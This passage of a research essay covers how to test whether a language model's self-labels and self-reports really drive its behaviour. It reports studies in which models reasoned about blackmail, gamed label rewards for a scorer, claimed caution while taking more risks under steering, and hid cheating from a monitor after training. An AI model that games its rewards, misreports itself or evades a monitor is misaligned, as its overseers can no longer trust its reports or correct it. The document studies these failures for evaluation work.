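Replacement text can fail to change a model's behavior because it doesn't fit the model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of adding a sentence to a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from elsewhere usually had small effects. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. If inserting a handwritten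 label changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model's own labels have no influence.

Deleted ideas can also come back later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues resampled the text until an idea was completely absent. Removing statements about self-preservation, which a reader would naturally take as the motive, had almost no effect on the blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. *RFEval* (2026) describes another complication, in which a model silently corrects a planted error instead of acting on it. This can look the same as a label that has no influence.

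Labels written after the action need a different version of the test. Changing a stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 can't affect the answer before it, but it might lead an agent to go back and check the mug. The experimenter can also change the conduct and see whether the label changes. If the log shows that the agent never washed the mug, its report should change to match.

### Changing the context, the stakes and the scoring

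A label that predicts conduct in a detached question-and-answer test may fail to predict it when the model is in the middle of a task. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) tested whether research agents would search again after seeing a set of results. Two versions of the test used the same task and results, but only one presented the results as coming from the model's own earlier search. In 91.9% of the cases where another search was the right choice and the model's decision differed between versions, the model searched again only when the results were not presented as its own.

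The developer can change the penalty for a mistake, as in the RiskEval experiments, and check whether the model's conduct changes as the label implies.

The developer can also compare what the agent does when told that its tags count toward its score, when told that nobody will read them, and when not asked for tags at all. Suppose it writes "explore" in 80% of steps when told the tags count and 35% when told nobody will read them, but reaches new rooms in 42% of steps both times. Its use of the tag then depends on the scoring, not on how much it explores. If it explores less when not asked for tags, writing them probably helped it explore.

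Højmark and colleagues trained contrasting beliefs about the grader into two copies of a model. This takes more resources than prompting but doesn't rely on the model believing the prompt. Testing every combination of settings also requires a lot of data. With two contexts, two levels of stakes and two scoring conditions, 1,000 steps leave 125 for each combination. If 80% of those are tagged, the interval for the difference between tagged and untagged steps extends about 21 points either way.

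### Steering what a model reports and what it does

If the same internal tendency produced both a model's self-description and its behavior, altering that tendency should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity as it processes text. They could apply the same steering while a model answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a game.

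They found directions by nine methods and tested them on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The behavior came from two games, in which turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further raises both the reward and the risk of loss. The self-reports came from two questionnaires, one on broad personality and one on risk-taking. The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which a direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

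| Where the directions came from | Changed behavior | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or broad personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seem to affect both, but much of their effect on behavior came from superficial cues such as words for large quantities. Removing twelve such cues from the directions left only 32% of the effect on behavior, too little to distinguish from random directions. The directions based on the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

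Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed behavior with one that changed self-report. When both pushed toward more risk or both toward less, behavior and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, behavior and self-report moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. They could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

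This suggests that a label reward could fail because training on questionnaire answers might mainly change whatever drives a model's self-reports, rather than its conduct. But the researchers steered models without training them, and training could strengthen the link between self-report and conduct. They cite an earlier study in which models trained to make risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

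The experiment covers one trait in mid-size models and measures single decisions instead of long tasks. Directions based on a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may reflect habits specific to that game more than a general willingness to take risks. The separation between self-report and behavior might be smaller for a label about the next action, such as a step tag.

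Information that can be read from a model's internal activity may not control its actions. Okcu and colleagues could predict from internal activity how settled a model was on its next move. But when they pushed that activity toward a particular move, the model switched to it in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random push. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a stronger effect in agents that asked users unnecessary questions. Pushing the agents' internal activity in one direction turned 72% to 100% of those questions into correct actions, depending on the model family, while random directions changed at most one case in 74. A developer who tests labels this way needs to compare the results with random directions and measure what the model does.

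### Keeping the tests out of training

A developer with a good consistency test may want to use it as a reward, as *Position* (2026) proposes. If a model's reasoning names a decisive factor, the experimenter changes that factor in the prompt and rewards the model when its behavior changes as the reasoning implies. Such training could connect what the model says to what it does, which ordinary label rewards fail to do.

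A model can also pass the replacement test by following its labels more closely, however bad the labels are. A household agent that enters a new room after "explore" and never after "continue" passes perfectly, even if it writes "explore" when it should be washing the mug. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that developers should judge consistency training by whether it links self-report and behavior inside the model, not only in its outputs.

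Training against a test can also destroy the evidence the test relies on. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning stopped revealing its cheating after it was trained to evade a monitor. Further training only partly reversed this.

Choosing between versions of a model by their test results is a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose a developer measures 20 versions separately, each with a true difference of 5 points between tagged and untagged steps and a standard error of 3.9 points. On average, the best of the 20 will have a measured difference of about 12 points, with the extra 7 points due to chance. The developer should therefore keep at least one set of tests that is not used to reward the model or choose a version, and should replace it once its results start to influence training.

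### Patterns of results and what to do about them

| Pattern of results | Likely failure | Rival explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags become more common, conduct stays the same, and the gap between tagged and untagged steps shrinks | The model writes the tag for the reward | Coding became less reliable, or the later tasks offered less to explore | Stop paying for the tag's presence and reward the conduct |
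| Labels match the log, but replacing them changes nothing | The label describes the action without influencing it | The replacement didn't fit, or the model silently corrected it | Repeat the test with text the model produced itself; if the result holds, use the label only as a record |
| Deleting a plan changes nothing, but replacing it changes the action | Possibly none, because the plan matches what the model does by default | The model treats the replacement as a new instruction | Test tasks where the plan and the default differ |
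| Labels are true and influential, but the agent finishes fewer tasks than a copy trained without the label reward | The model changes its conduct to suit labels that are easy to earn | The two training runs differ by chance | Repeat both runs, then reduce or remove the label reward |
| Confidence or failure reports become more accurate while answers get worse | The model fails in ways that are easy to report | The model now declines questions it used to guess | Count refusals separately and keep the label's reward from affecting the answer |
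| Labels improve only when the model expects them to count | The model writes labels to suit the scorer | The instruction about scoring changed how the model understood the task | Reword the instruction, then audit labels at random in ordinary use |
| Self-reports change, but behavior doesn't | Training changed only how the model describes itself | The questionnaire and the task measure different things | Ask about the specific act and train that act directly |
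| The model passes tests used in training but fails new ones | The model learned the tests | The new tests are harder | Compare both sets on the untrained model and keep the new tests out of training |
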